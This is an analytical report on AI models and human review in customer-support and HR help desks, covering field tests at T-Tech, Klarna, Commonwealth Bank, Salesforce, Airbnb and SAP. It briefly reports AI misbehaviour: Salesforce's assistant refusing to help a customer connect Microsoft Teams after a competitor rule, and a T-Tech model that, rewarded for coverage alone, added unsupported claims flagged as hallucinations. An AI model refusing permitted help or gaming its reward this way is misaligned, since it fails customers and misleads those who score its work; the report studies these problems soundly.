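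In the first test, the software completed 45% of sessions without a support agent. That figure is generous because it includes sessions in which the software waited for a customer who never replied. Some of those customers had probably got what they needed, and others may have given up.

Average staff time per customer fell from 227 seconds, when staff handled everyone, to 139, but the cases that still reached staff were probably longer than the earlier average. If 45% of customers took no staff time, the others averaged about 253 seconds (139 ÷ 0.55). This figure is rough because the 45% counts sessions and the times are per customer, but it suggests that the software mostly took the quicker cases.

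The second test is more relevant to a company that already has a chatbot. In that test, the older chatbot already handled some of the simple requests, so the new system had less left to save. Such a company should expect a saving closer to 16% than 39%.

The third test is the most useful for judging human review because it is a randomised field comparison of the same AI with and without a particular human check. The three large studies of drafting tools had no such comparison. The test covers only the final confirmation, since in both groups the system passed uncertain actions to a support agent. Skipping that confirmation saved 37.5 seconds per customer, worth 31 cents at $30 an hour. Under the second rule, the confirmation is worth keeping if it prevents more than 31 cents' worth of errors per customer, for example one $40 mistake in every 100 cases.

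### No significant difference does not mean equal quality

The quality scores are the evidence on whether the confirmation prevented that many errors. Borovkov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how correctly cases were resolved in any of the three tests. Their method was better than most because the company's quality department used the same scoring form as for its own staff, which takes off points for misinformation, missed steps and premature closing. When three raters scored the same chat, they largely agreed.

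But the paper doesn't report the scores, so readers can't see how large the differences were or which way they went. A non-significant result could come from two equally good systems, or from a real loss too small for the sample to detect.

The sample size gives an idea of what the third test could have missed. The department scored 400 chats a day for each slice of its traffic, enough to estimate that day's average to within about 3 points, assuming that individual scores have a standard deviation of 30. If it did this in both groups on all seven days, each group had 2,800 scored chats. The margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 points:

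1.96 × 30 × √(2 ÷ 2,800) ≈ 1.6

So even if both groups had the same average score, true quality could have fallen by 1.6 points. If a serious mistake takes 50 points off a chat's score, that fall would mean about three more serious mistakes per 100 customers. If each mistake cost more than about $10, the total would outweigh the 31 cents saved per customer. The results therefore don't show whether the final confirmation was worth its cost.

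A non-inferiority test would settle this better. The company decides beforehand how much quality it is willing to lose, say one point, and removes the check only if the whole margin of error lies within that limit. It would need about 6,900 scored chats in each group to get the margin down to one point, or roughly 17 days of sampling at the same rate, which isn't much for a service of this size.

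An average can also hide rare disasters. If removing the check caused one ruinous mistake in every 5,000 cases, the average score would barely move, and the second rule might still favour keeping it. A company should count serious errors separately and keep the confirmation for actions it can't undo.

T-Tech's safeguards also depend on staffing. The system can return a type of problem to human approval within moments, but only if enough people are on duty. A company that cuts those jobs when it removes the check can't bring it back as quickly.

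### Klarna never ran its support without people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is probably the most cited example of a company that replaced its support staff with AI and regretted it. The early results were good, according to figures published in 2024 by Klarna's supplier, OpenAI. In its first month, the AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time support agents. Customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

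Klarna reported these figures itself, without a comparison group. The time saving may partly reflect easy cases, because a customer who only wants to know when a payment is due would need less than 11 minutes with a human agent too. The fall in repeat inquiries is more interesting, as Alibaba's drafts produced no such improvement. A plausible reason is that Klarna's AI assistant could manage refunds and returns, while Alibaba's drafts didn't let staff do anything new. But a before-and-after figure for repeat inquiries from one month could also reflect a quieter season or a change in how Klarna counts them.

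In a May 2025 interview, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person.

Siemiatkowski's remark about quality could apply to cheap outsourced support as much as to the chatbot, though many later accounts treat it as an admission that the AI had failed. According to the same interview, Klarna was still paying for "the few thousand human agents" at outside companies, and the new recruits were a pilot of two people. He hoped that such recruits would eventually replace the outsourced staff. He gave no measurements of quality for the outsourced support or the chatbot.

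Other evidence also suggests that the chatbot was limited rather than disastrous. Ivanova quotes Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024. He found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person, so it worked mainly as a filter.

Klarna did not go back to its old staffing either. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was still "AI-first" and was not replacing employees who left, apart from the freelance support agents. By November 2025, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025), Siemiatkowski was saying that the AI assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna reported that its total headcount was 49% lower than in late 2022. According to Customer Experience Dive, Klarna plans to have AI answer the easy questions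 while human help becomes a "VIP experience".

Klarna has adjusted how customers reach a person and who employs that person, but it hasn't published a comparison of how good the service was with more or fewer people.

### Commonwealth Bank cut the jobs before the calls had fallen

Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a clearer case of a reversal. In July 2025 it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. These were half of the 90 jobs it was cutting at the time, according to the Cootamundra Herald. The bot's job was to sort and route incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank said the bot had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week (ITPro).

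The staff disagreed. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members say that call volumes were rising, the bank was offering overtime and team leaders had to answer calls themselves. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank withdrew the redundancies, apologised to the staff and said its assessment had not "adequately consider[ed] all relevant business considerations". It let them keep their jobs, move to another role or leave voluntarily.

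That statement doesn't show who was right about the calls, and the union had an obvious interest in the dispute. But the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cuts. A drop of 2,000 calls a week across 45 jobs is about 44 calls per person. To fill a 38-hour week, each call would have to take more than 50 minutes of work. The bank may have had other reasons to think the jobs unnecessary, but it didn't publish any.

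Cutting staff before knowing how many calls the bot would handle probably made the problem worse. For example, a service that receives 10,000 calls a week might expect a bot to remove 2,000 of them and cut its staff to match. If the bot removes only 1,000, the remaining staff have capacity for 8,000 calls but receive 9,000, so they have to work overtime. If the service had waited a few months before cutting staff, the same forecasting error would have led only to some idle time.

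### Salesforce moved people from answering to testing

Salesforce's account of its own support desk is unusually detailed, but it also serves as advertising, since the company sells software to support departments. In late 2024 Salesforce began offering its AI assistant, Agentforce, on its help site. *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes a cautious start, with a tenth of logged-in users and fewer than 150 conversations in the first week, so that staff could read them.

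They found mistakes that customer ratings might not have exposed. The AI assistant recommended a competitor's product. After the team told it not to discuss competitors, it refused to help a customer connect Microsoft Teams. It also answered a question about a recent update with release notes from 2018, because the help site had too many articles on the same subject. The team deleted articles that nobody had used for a year.

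Ten months after the launch, Salesforce reported 45,000 conversations a week, with about 85% resolved. Customers could still ask for a person at any time, and the system also treated swearing and other signs of frustration as a request for one.

The article doesn't explain what counts as resolved. Stauber, a senior director at Salesforce, gives lower figures for answer quality: 60% of the AI assistant's answers passed an early test and 76% passed a later one. To pass, an answer has to be relevant, correct and complete. Both measures can be accurate, since a customer may get a good answer after a poor one, or find an incomplete answer sufficient. But the gap could also mean that some "resolved" conversations ended because the customer gave up.

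The test covers only the first answer in a conversation, uses invented questions based on real support data, and relies on an AI system to decide whether each answer passes. The set of questions also grew from about a hundred to several hundred, so the 60% and the 76% may not come from equally difficult tests. Stauber adds that when an answer failed, staff sometimes found that the pass criteria were wrong. Correcting the criteria raises the score without improving the answers.

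Salesforce has removed people from most of the conversations the AI assistant handles, but support engineers still help write the criteria. Employees with a new job title, evaluation manager, review the failed answers and label what went wrong.

The number of jobs it removed is harder to establish. LatestLY's *Salesforce Layoffs 2026* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Marc Benioff, spoke of a fall in support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and ITPro's *‘They’re more productive than ever’* reports that he spoke of a cut of roughly half. According to People Matters' *Salesforce says fewer support roles needed as AI cuts workload, redeploys employees*, a spokesperson said the company no longer needed to replace support engineers who left and had moved "hundreds" of employees to other work. In April 2026, LatestLY's *Salesforce Layoffs Update* described the whole change of about 4,000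 roles as redeployment. The public statements don't explain the gap between "hundreds" and 4,000, or address whether customers whose cases still reached a person waited longer or got worse help.

The company has since committed more money to automated support. In June 2026 Salesforce (2026) announced that it would buy Fin, formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion. Fin's AI assistant is meant to resolve customers' queries from start to finish. The planned purchase is evidence of what Salesforce expects to sell, but not of how good the assistant's answers are without review.

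### How often do companies reverse the cuts?

Large cuts to customer service staff are less common than headlines about companies reversing them suggest. IT-Online's *Customer service jobs lost to AI are coming back* (2026) reports that only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner in October 2025 had reduced staff because of AI. Most had kept the same number of people while serving more customers. Gartner predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed job cuts on AI will rehire people for similar work under other job titles, but it also says that wider economic conditions influenced most of the recent cuts. Some companies may therefore rehire because business has improved, regardless of how well their AI works.

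A company can also keep its people and change their work. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that can handle about 47% of customer enquiries. International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that the company retrained many of the affected employees as interior design advisers instead of cutting about 8,500 jobs. The design business had sales of €1.3 billion in 2024, but the article doesn't say how much of that came from the retrained staff or how the quality of customer support changed.

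A survey of nearly 2,000 US hiring managers by Robert Half, a staffing firm, is the usual source for claims that regret over AI job cuts is widespread. Its best-known figure is 32%, but two International Business Times UK articles define it differently. In *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, it is the share of all the managers surveyed whose organisation had cut a job because of AI and then rehired for it. In the opening of *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*, it is the share who rehired among only those managers who had made such a cut. If half of the managers had cut a job, the second definition would mean that 16% of all those surveyed had reversed a cut.

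The survey covers many kinds of work besides support, and a staffing firm earns money when companies rehire. Its most relevant finding is that 38% of the managers who reported rehiring said the AI had needed more human oversight or quality control than they expected. In terms of the second rule, they had probably underestimated either how often the AI would be wrong or how much its errors would cost.

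Nobody has a reliable count of reversals in customer support. The Associated Press' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* says it is hard to know how often they happen, partly because companies don't always announce them. The list of examples leaves out companies that rehired without announcing it and companies that cut staff with no loss of quality, since neither group has much reason to publish its error rates.

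## Do experts' corrections improve the system?

A support agent who corrects a draft helps one customer, but if the company also repairs whatever made the draft wrong, the correction helps later customers who ask the same thing.

To improve the system with a correction, the company has to record it, make sure it is right, and then change the documents, the search or the language model. Suppose a draft promises Ines sixteen weeks of leave and the support agent changes it to twelve. The mistake may have come from the documents, the search or the model. The edited reply looks the same in each case, so a company that saves only the final text can't tell what to fix.

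*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes several ways to train a model on edits. Developers can have the model imitate the edited version, show it both versions with the edited one marked as better, or give it a lower score the more the user changed. All of these methods treat the edit as an improvement, but some edits only reflect one person's taste. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a precaution for edits to case summaries at Airbnb. The software logs each summary point before and after the edit, a language model and human reviewers compare the two, and only clear improvements go into the training data.

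### Four kinds of feedback at Airbnb

Airbnb's pilot of its drafting tool is the most detailed account of such a loop. Zhao and colleagues had 40 support agents give feedback on AI drafts while they served customers in the United States. Customers wrote through a messaging channel where a reply could take hours, so the staff were under less pressure than in a live chat. They covered more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person per day, and gave four kinds of feedback:

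| Feedback | What the support agent does | What it mainly trains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | Picks the better of two drafts and marks how much better it is | The model that writes drafts |
| Adoption | Records whether they used the draft, and why | The model that writes drafts |
| Relevance | Scores the documents behind the draft | The search |
| Missing knowledge | Adds a policy or fact that they needed and the system had not found | The search |

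A human expert and a language model then compared the feedback with the reply the support agent had sent. This exposes contradictions, such as an agent preferring one draft but sending the other, or quoting a refund amount without recording where it came from. Another automatic filter removed 14% of the examples meant for the search and 35% of those meant for the writing model.

Comparing the feedback with the sent reply checks whether the feedback is consistent, which is easier than checking whether it is correct. A support agent who marks an outdated article as relevant and then quotes it accurately would pass this check.

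### How large were the gains?

Airbnb measured its search by recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds, and precision, the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. If four articles are relevant to Ines's question and the search returns ten documents, including three of those four, recall is 75% (3 ÷ 4) and precision is 30% (3 ÷ 10). Airbnb calculated recall for the first 75 documents out of about 10,000, and precision for the eight that ended up at the top of the ranking.

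Zhao and colleagues compared the original models with two retrained versions. One had learned from Airbnb's older kind of feedback, which people gave afterwards in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and the other from the live feedback. All scores here are out of 100:

| Measure | Original | Older feedback | Live feedback | Gain over original, in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
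| Recall | 63.4 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 7.4 | 11.7% |
| Precision | 35.7 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 5.3 | 14.8% |
| Helpfulness | 65.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 5.5 | 8.4% |
| Citations matching a person's | 9.7 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 38.1% |
| Correct replies | 85.1 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 3.1 | 3.6% |

The paper's headline figures are relative gains, which sound larger than absolute ones. A 14.8% gain in precision means that about 3.3 of the top eight documents were relevant instead of 2.9. The paper also reports that the adoption rate rose by 4.5%, but it doesn't give the starting rate or specify whether the rise is relative or in percentage points. Its other figures don't make this clear, because it uses a percent sign both for a lead over the older feedback measured in points and for another measured in relative terms.

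Much of the improvement came from retraining on feedback of any kind. The older method accounts for about half of the gain in recall and 70% of the gain in precision. The live method accounts for the remaining 3.8 points of recall and 1.6 points of precision, though these figures may slightly overstate its benefit because the test cases also came from the live programme.

The most important figure for customers is probably the share of incorrect replies, which fell from 14.9% to 11.8%, or by about a fifth. But these scores are for drafts, and Zhao and colleagues leave customer satisfaction and time to resolution for later studies, so the pilot doesn't show whether customers got better service.

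Drafts that staff prefer may not be better in use. Airbnb's helpfulness score comes partly from a model trained on support agents' preferences. When the team trained the writing model on drafts that staff had clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 69.4 to 76.6, but the citation score fell from 12.3 to 10.9. When the team used only preferred drafts that staff had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 71.8, but the citation score rose to 13.7. Staff may be more careful about sources when they have to send the reply.

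In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in live service at T-Tech. They trained one version of a bank's AI assistant to follow the templates that support staff use. In a test on past cases, it beat the version without this training in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. But with real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human agent, while the other version closed 84.4%.

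Better search doesn't guarantee better answers either. When Stoianov and colleagues replaced the AI assistant's search results with the right passages, the share of answers flagged for hallucination fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. But that system had only 12 files to search, and better search has more room to help in a collection of 10,000 documents.

### Feedback takes time that the efficiency claim leaves out

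Support agents can't stop for several minutes during a live chat to rate documents, so Airbnb tested whether they could give feedback afterwards. In about 2,000 cases, agents gave feedback either during the conversation or after it ended. The delay made no real difference to feedback on preference, adoption or relevance. For missing knowledge, raters agreed with 76.5% of immediate feedback and 63.9% of delayed feedback. A likely reason is that agents can still look at the drafts and documents afterwards, but may have forgotten which rule they had to look up elsewhere.

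The 12.6-point gap averages the judgments of human raters and a language model. The gap was 6.5 points in the human raters' judgments and 18.5 in the language model's, so the true benefit of asking immediately may be smaller than 12.6 points. It still seems sensible to have staff report missing knowledge at once where the channel allows a short delay, and leave the rest until the customer has a reply, as Zhao and colleagues recommend.

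The paper's appendix gives the time that each kind of feedback took:

| Feedback | Median, minutes | Mean, minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Adoption | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Relevance | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Missing knowledge | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Zhao and colleagues prefer the medians because a few very long times pull the means up, and some of those may come from people who left the form open while they did something else. But a company pays for the total time, which has to be calculated from means. The means come to almost 16 minutes per case, or 10 minutes without the extremes. At 11 cases a day, 10 minutes each is nearly two hours of a support agent's day. Even the medians would give about an hour.

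The paper states that these 40 people stayed about as productive as colleagues who gave no feedback, but it reports no figures. Similar productivity would be surprising unless the channel left them with idle time.

The efficiency gain the paper claims is that Airbnb can update its models in weeks instead of three months. Faster updates help when policies change often, but that doesn't mean they take less labour. At 10 minutes each, 5,000 cases take more than 800 hours.

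Whether those hours pay off depends on how many later cases benefit. Suppose the adoption rate rose by 4.5 percentage points and each extra adopted draft saved two minutes. The average case would then take 0.09 minutes less (0.045 × 2), and the company would need about 555,000 cases to recover the time. A platform with thousands of support agents might get there quickly, since feedback from 40 people improves the drafts for everyone. An HR desk with 20,000 questions a year would need almost 28 years. (This counts only staff time. Fewer wrong answers could be worth much more.)

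### At T-Tech, many rejections were a matter of taste

Giving feedback in T-Tech's system takes support agents almost no extra time, because they only accept a suggestion or do something else. But a rejection is weak evidence that a suggestion was bad, because agents also reject acceptable ones. Borovkov and colleagues estimated that 37.2% of all rejections were of acceptable suggestions. They based this estimate on 100 examples from each of seven groups of rejections, so sampling error alone could shift it by about four percentage points in either direction.

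Even a justified rejection can teach the model the wrong thing. Borovkov and colleagues think that up to 26% of rejections may come from the way their software assembles and shortens the conversation before the model sees it. If the customer's key message is missing, the support agent's correction is right, but the model cannot work it out from what it was shown, so training on that example encourages it to guess. The company needs to fix the software that prepares the input.

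Despite this noise, the corrections helped. The team collected them during a week of normal work and added them to records of what staff usually do. They then tested how often the retrained model chose the same action as the support agent, both on ordinary cases and on 2,500 hard ones where staff had rejected an earlier suggestion:

| Ordinary records | Corrections | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy on hard cases |
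| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 170,000 | none | 71.3% | 14.9% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.1% | 25.7% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.5% | 25.7% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.1% | 20.0% |

Adding 40,000 corrections raised accuracy on hard cases by 10.8 percentage points, with almost no loss elsewhere. The model's choice still differed from the support agent's in three out of four hard cases, though some of its choices would have been acceptable.

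The last row shows that corrections work best when added to a large set of ordinary records. Airbnb similarly found that models retrained on a mix of old and new feedback ranked documents better than models retrained on new feedback alone, even for recent cases. Small differences in T-Tech's results deserve little weight, however. One mix with 100,000 ordinary records did worse on ordinary cases than another with 50,000, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

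How the company used the corrections also mattered. In the successful runs, the model imitated what the support agent had done. When the researchers instead showed it pairs that marked the rejected suggestion as worse and the correction as better, accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 76.0% to 70.0% with one method and to 68.7% with another.

The noise in the rejections probably explains part of this. If a support agent rejects a good reply only because they want a warmer greeting, training a model to imitate the warmer version does no harm, but training it to avoid the original may stop it from giving a good reply. Borovkov and colleagues suggest asking staff for more than a yes or no, for example whether a suggestion was wrong, incomplete or fine after a small edit. That would make the feedback more useful but take more of the staff's time, as Airbnb's did.

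### Staff know things the AI assistant cannot look up

In a later project at T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues started from 2,760 past replies that support agents had written themselves about a scheme that rewards customers for inviting friends. They used a language model to split the replies into 8,680 factual claims, then checked each claim against the documents and customer records that the AI assistant can open. These sources fully supported 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had nothing left to resolve.

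About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the AI assistant's sources. Staff may well have seen the full records, so the finding doesn't mean that a quarter of what they wrote was false. But a model that imitates such replies learns to state facts it can't check.

The company used the two kinds of claim differently. Editors and developers went through the unsupported ones to find missing rules and missing access to data, and revised the documents and tools. The supported ones went into training, where the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. Leaving aside a bonus for searching and some penalties, the score is

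*p* × (0.3 + 0.7 × *c*)

where *p* is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved evidence supports, and *c* measures how much of the supported content of the human reply it covers. An answer that is fully supported but covers none of the human reply scores 0.3. One that covers everything but has evidence for only half of its claims scores 0.5. The balance between the two matters a great deal. When the team rewarded coverage alone, 76.7% of the model's answers were flagged for hallucination, even though every claim it earned credit for was one the team had verified. Nothing stopped it from adding others.

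Experts' reviews also became part of the score. Quality assessors read 674 of the AI assistant's answers, and the team turned the recurring mistakes into 14 yes-or-no checks, such as whether an answer leaves out when a bonus arrives, and kept ten. The team then replaced a general penalty for breaking rules with these ten checks and a penalty for missing the customer's point, which cut flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1%. Because both were introduced together, their effects can't be separated. Reviewing 674 answers is far less work than making 40,000 corrections.

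In an eight-day randomised test, the finished system did better than the bank's older scripted chatbot. The rate of repeat contact within 48 hours was 28.9%, compared with 34.1% for the chatbot, and experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the reviewed conversations, compared with 25.9%. Airbnb's pilot lacks customer outcomes like these. However, the test compared two entirely different systems, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from what the staff had written.

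### The answer that stays in an email

Many companies collect no feedback when an expert answers a hard question. For example, an employee named Ines asks about adopting her partner's child. The AI assistant finds nothing, so the case goes to an HR specialist, who looks into it and emails her the answer. Ines is satisfied and the case closes, but nobody updates the knowledge base. When a colleague asks the same question three weeks later, someone in HR has to work it out again.

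*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard for different programs to record human decisions about AI work in the same format, and illustrates it with an almost identical story about adoption leave. The AI assistant sends the HR team a short question with three possible answers: adoption counts the same as birth, it counts differently, or each case needs its own decision. The software saves the team's answer, and the assistant uses it the next time. If nobody replies by the deadline, the third answer applies.

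When a person edits a draft, CHAP would store the exact change, the reason for it, and whether the person kept the AI's decision and only improved the wording. This would separate edits made for taste from edits that fix errors, which can't be done with T-Tech's rejections.

CHAP is a draft specification with working code and no field results. It lists empirical evaluation as future work, and warns that human corrections are "not infallible labels" and that extra recording could lead to mechanical approval. The thirty seconds that the HR specialist needs in its example is illustrative, not a measurement.

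The shortcut in this example could also mislead employees. The AI assistant asks a specialist because the policy doesn't explicitly cover adoption, yet the saved answer cites a section of that policy. The next employee would be told that the policy settles the question, when the answer actually came from one specialist tapping a button. The saved entry also has no field for country, owner or expiry date. At a company like SAP, where many articles differ only by region, an answer that is correct for Vienna could be shown to someone in Berlin. A safer design would treat the specialist's answer as a proposed change to the article and require the policy's owner to approve it before anyone else sees it.

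Other companies have automated this step in technical support. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes an assistant for users of big-data systems that sorts closed support tickets and turns them into written procedures for its knowledge base. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes Vigil, an AI assistant at ByteDance's cloud business that stays in the conversation after a human expert takes over. When Vigil can't answer a question, it waits for the expert's solution and saves it as a new question and answer.

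This feeds the expert's reply back into the system without extra work for the expert, and it suits outages, where a workaround may be useful to other customers within the hour. But an expert's reply to one customer often depends on details that the saved version leaves out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but call it temporary, because later conversations reuse the entry. That may be reasonable for a cloud outage, where a bad fix fails quickly, but an employee given the wrong leave entitlement might not find out for months.

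### When the system learns from mistakes nobody noticed

A company runs a bigger risk if it treats every accepted draft as a good example. Suppose adoption leave has changed from sixteen weeks to twelve, but the article still gives the old number. Forty employees ask, and all forty drafts give the old number too. Support agents who don't know the new rule send 38 of them, and one who knows it corrects the other two. If the company trains the model on all forty replies, the wrong answer will appear in the training data nineteen times as often as the right one. The model will then give the old number with more confidence, perhaps even after someone has updated the article.

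Errors that most reviewers share survive review and all push the system in the same direction. Ordinary slips do less damage because they vary and partly cancel out. Testing may also miss the shared errors. If the company builds its test questions from replies that staff have sent, a model that repeats an outdated rule in those replies will be marked correct.

At ByteDance, Vigil's answers come with an "Accept" button, and the system treats a click as proof that the answer is right. Experts can click it, but so can the customer, who asked because they didn't know the answer. The system saves accepted answers and can show them in later conversations, where they can collect more clicks.

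Research on models that train on their own output gives some idea of where this can lead. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) found that, over many rounds of such training on a small model, adding fresh human text slowed the harmful effects but did not cancel them. A support desk is closer to a case where new human and new AI text arrive together, which theorists have studied less, according to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026). In one earlier experiment with such a mix, the text stayed coherent but became less varied. These studies don't include support agents choosing which drafts to keep, which should help, or outdated articles, which should hurt. Airbnb's pilot was too short to show any such effects.

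Selective automation makes the problem harder to see. When the software acts alone, nobody accepts or rejects its answers, so corrections come only from cases where its confidence was low. A high-confidence mistake produces no feedback unless a customer complains or an auditor finds it. T-Tech partly guards against this by regularly replacing its training data. When warning signs appear, it also sends the affected type of problem back to staff and retrains the software on what they do. Old mistakes eventually drop out, provided that staff handle those cases correctly.

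Checking claims against documents, as Stoianov and colleagues do, keeps unsupported statements out of the training data. It would not catch the sixteen-week error, because the outdated article supports that figure. To catch such errors, the company needs some answers that the AI assistant has not influenced. It could withhold the assistant's draft in a small random share of cases, have an expert answer from the current rules, and use those replies for testing.

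In *CARE* (2026), a method for retraining customer-service models on their own experience, a new version must score at least as well as the current one on a separate evaluation before the two are compared live. The paper points out that nothing can certify a whole support conversation as correct. Such an evaluation is therefore only as reliable as its answer key, which someone who knows the current rules has to write and revise whenever a rule changes.

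## What has been shown in HR help services?

An answer key is harder to write for an HR service than for most support desks, because the right answer depends on who is asking. One employee in SAP's question set asks how to take half a day of holiday, and the reference answer is that people in that country can only take full days. The opposite may be correct for an employee elsewhere. The right answer can also depend on the employee's contract. Public Services and Procurement Canada (2024), the department that pays Canada's federal employees, has explored AI that would do calculations from collective agreements, the contracts that employers negotiate with unions.

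HR questions are also more private than most. Asking about sick pay can reveal an illness, and each colleague who checks the answer learns about it. Employees can lose wages or a legal right because of a mistake, for example if they miss a deadline for claiming leave. They also have to use whatever HR service their employer provides, while a shopper who dislikes a store's chatbot can go to another store.

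Many of the questions are nevertheless simple. The ten most common at SAP include how to view a payslip online and how to check remaining leave. The list also includes questions whose answers depend on local rules, such as whether employees are paid during maternity leave and whether someone who falls ill on holiday can claim the days back.

### How SAP's experts built the chatbot

The HR experts working with Afzal and colleagues compiled about 48,000 of the questions in SAP's set. The other 41,000 or so came from employees who had used earlier versions of the chatbot. Software matched each employee question to the most similar expert question, and the experts then made their corrections.

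They then helped write the prompt, the standing instructions the language model receives with every question. In each round they judged between 10 and 100 answers, and the researchers changed the prompt to deal with the main complaints. The final instructions were to stay under 150 words, name the country or company that an answer applies to, and never make anything up. If the article didn't contain the answer, the model was to tell the employee to open an HR ticket.

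The researchers trained an embedding model on SAP's own questions to find the right article. It put the correct article first for 22% of test questions, compared with 11% for OpenAI's general-purpose embedding model. They also had a language model rewrite the question before the search, for instance as a list of likely topics or as several different wordings. None of these methods improved on the 11%, although combining several wordings helped slightly on a set of public forum questions.

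These figures understate how well the search worked, because SAP had many near-copies of each article. The test accepted a near-copy only if it differed from the chosen article by fewer than 100 single-character changes, so a version with one extra section counted as a failure even if it gave the same answer. Part of the trained model's lead may also come from having learned which version was most common. But some failures could have been articles for the wrong region, and the score doesn't distinguish those from harmless near-copies.

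### What the expert thought of the answers

One HR expert scored 100 answers each from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT and from LongT5, a much smaller language model that the researchers had trained on SAP's data.

| Expert's average score, from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LongT5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readability | 4.76 | 4.31 | 4.02 |
| Relevance | 4.67 | 4.31 | 3.46 |
| Truthfulness | 4.41 | 4.09 | 3.67 |
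| Usability | 4.11 | 3.32 | 2.59 |

GPT-4's average of 4.41 for truthfulness is surprisingly high for a system that rarely found the designated article. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning and general knowledge made up for wrong articles. The near-copies offer a more reassuring explanation, since many of the "wrong" articles would have contained the right answer. If GPT-4 did answer from general knowledge, that would be a fault in an HR service, because an employee asking about parental leave needs the employer's policy. The prompt told the model to send the employee to a person instead.

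The average also doesn't show how many answers were false. A score of 4.41 could mean that many answers were slightly imprecise, or that 85 were perfect and 15 were completely false. Employees would be much worse off in the second case.

### Can software do the expert's scoring?

Since experts' time is expensive, the researchers also tested whether automatic scores could replace the expert's ratings. The simplest automatic scores count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. On BLEU, one such score, LongT5 scored 0.41, against 0.28 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for ChatGPT, but the expert rated LongT5 the lowest of the three on all four criteria.

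The study also used language models as scorers, through G-Eval, a method of prompting a model to give marks, and Prometheus, an open model trained for marking. Their average scores were sometimes very close to the expert's. For truthfulness, G-Eval gave ChatGPT 4.12 and the expert gave it 4.09. But for usability, G-Eval gave it 4.67 and the expert only 3.32, and Prometheus marked its readability more than a point below the expert's score. Given these gaps, Afzal and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the scores come very close to human evaluation on average.

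The two scorers can give similar averages and still disagree about individual answers. Spearman's correlation measures how similarly they rank the answers. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Agreement with the expert | LongT5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-Eval, truthfulness | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Prometheus, truthfulness | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
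| G-Eval, usability | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Prometheus, usability | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| BLEU | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

On truthfulness, G-Eval agreed with the expert least about answers from GPT-4, the best model. This may be partly because GPT-4's answers mostly got high marks, so the differences to rank were smaller. The estimates are also rough, since with 100 answers, a measured correlation of 0.45 could easily reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.6.

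Agreement at this level may be good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot on truthfulness, where G-Eval ranked the three models in the same order as the expert, but it is too low to decide which individual answers can go out unchecked. The paper calls these scorers "reference-free", but the prompts in its appendix include the experts' model answer for comparison. So the software can take over some of the marking, but it still needs model answers from experts. Newer language models would probably mark better, though a company would need its own experts to confirm that.

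### What the SAP study left out

The study does not report how many hours the experts worked, which a company would need to know to weigh the cost. It also did not follow employees to find out whether they got the right leave, contacted HR less or acted on a wrong answer.

The study also didn't test a version without the experts, so the scores show how good the answers were after the experts' work, but not how much of that was due to them. The researchers could have measured this by giving GPT-4 the same articles with a plain one-line instruction, then asking an expert to score both sets of answers without knowing which was which. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that experts can take part at each stage, but weak evidence of how much they improve the answers.

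### HR-Agent: keeping records away from the large model

Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that using OpenAI's closed models raises privacy concerns. *HR-Agent* (Xu, Desai and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Amazon, describes a prototype designed to address those concerns. It fills in forms such as time-off requests and medical claims. One small model identifies which fields the employee's message could fill, and another copies the relevant words from the message. The system then asks for any missing information, and the employee confirms the details before it submits anything.

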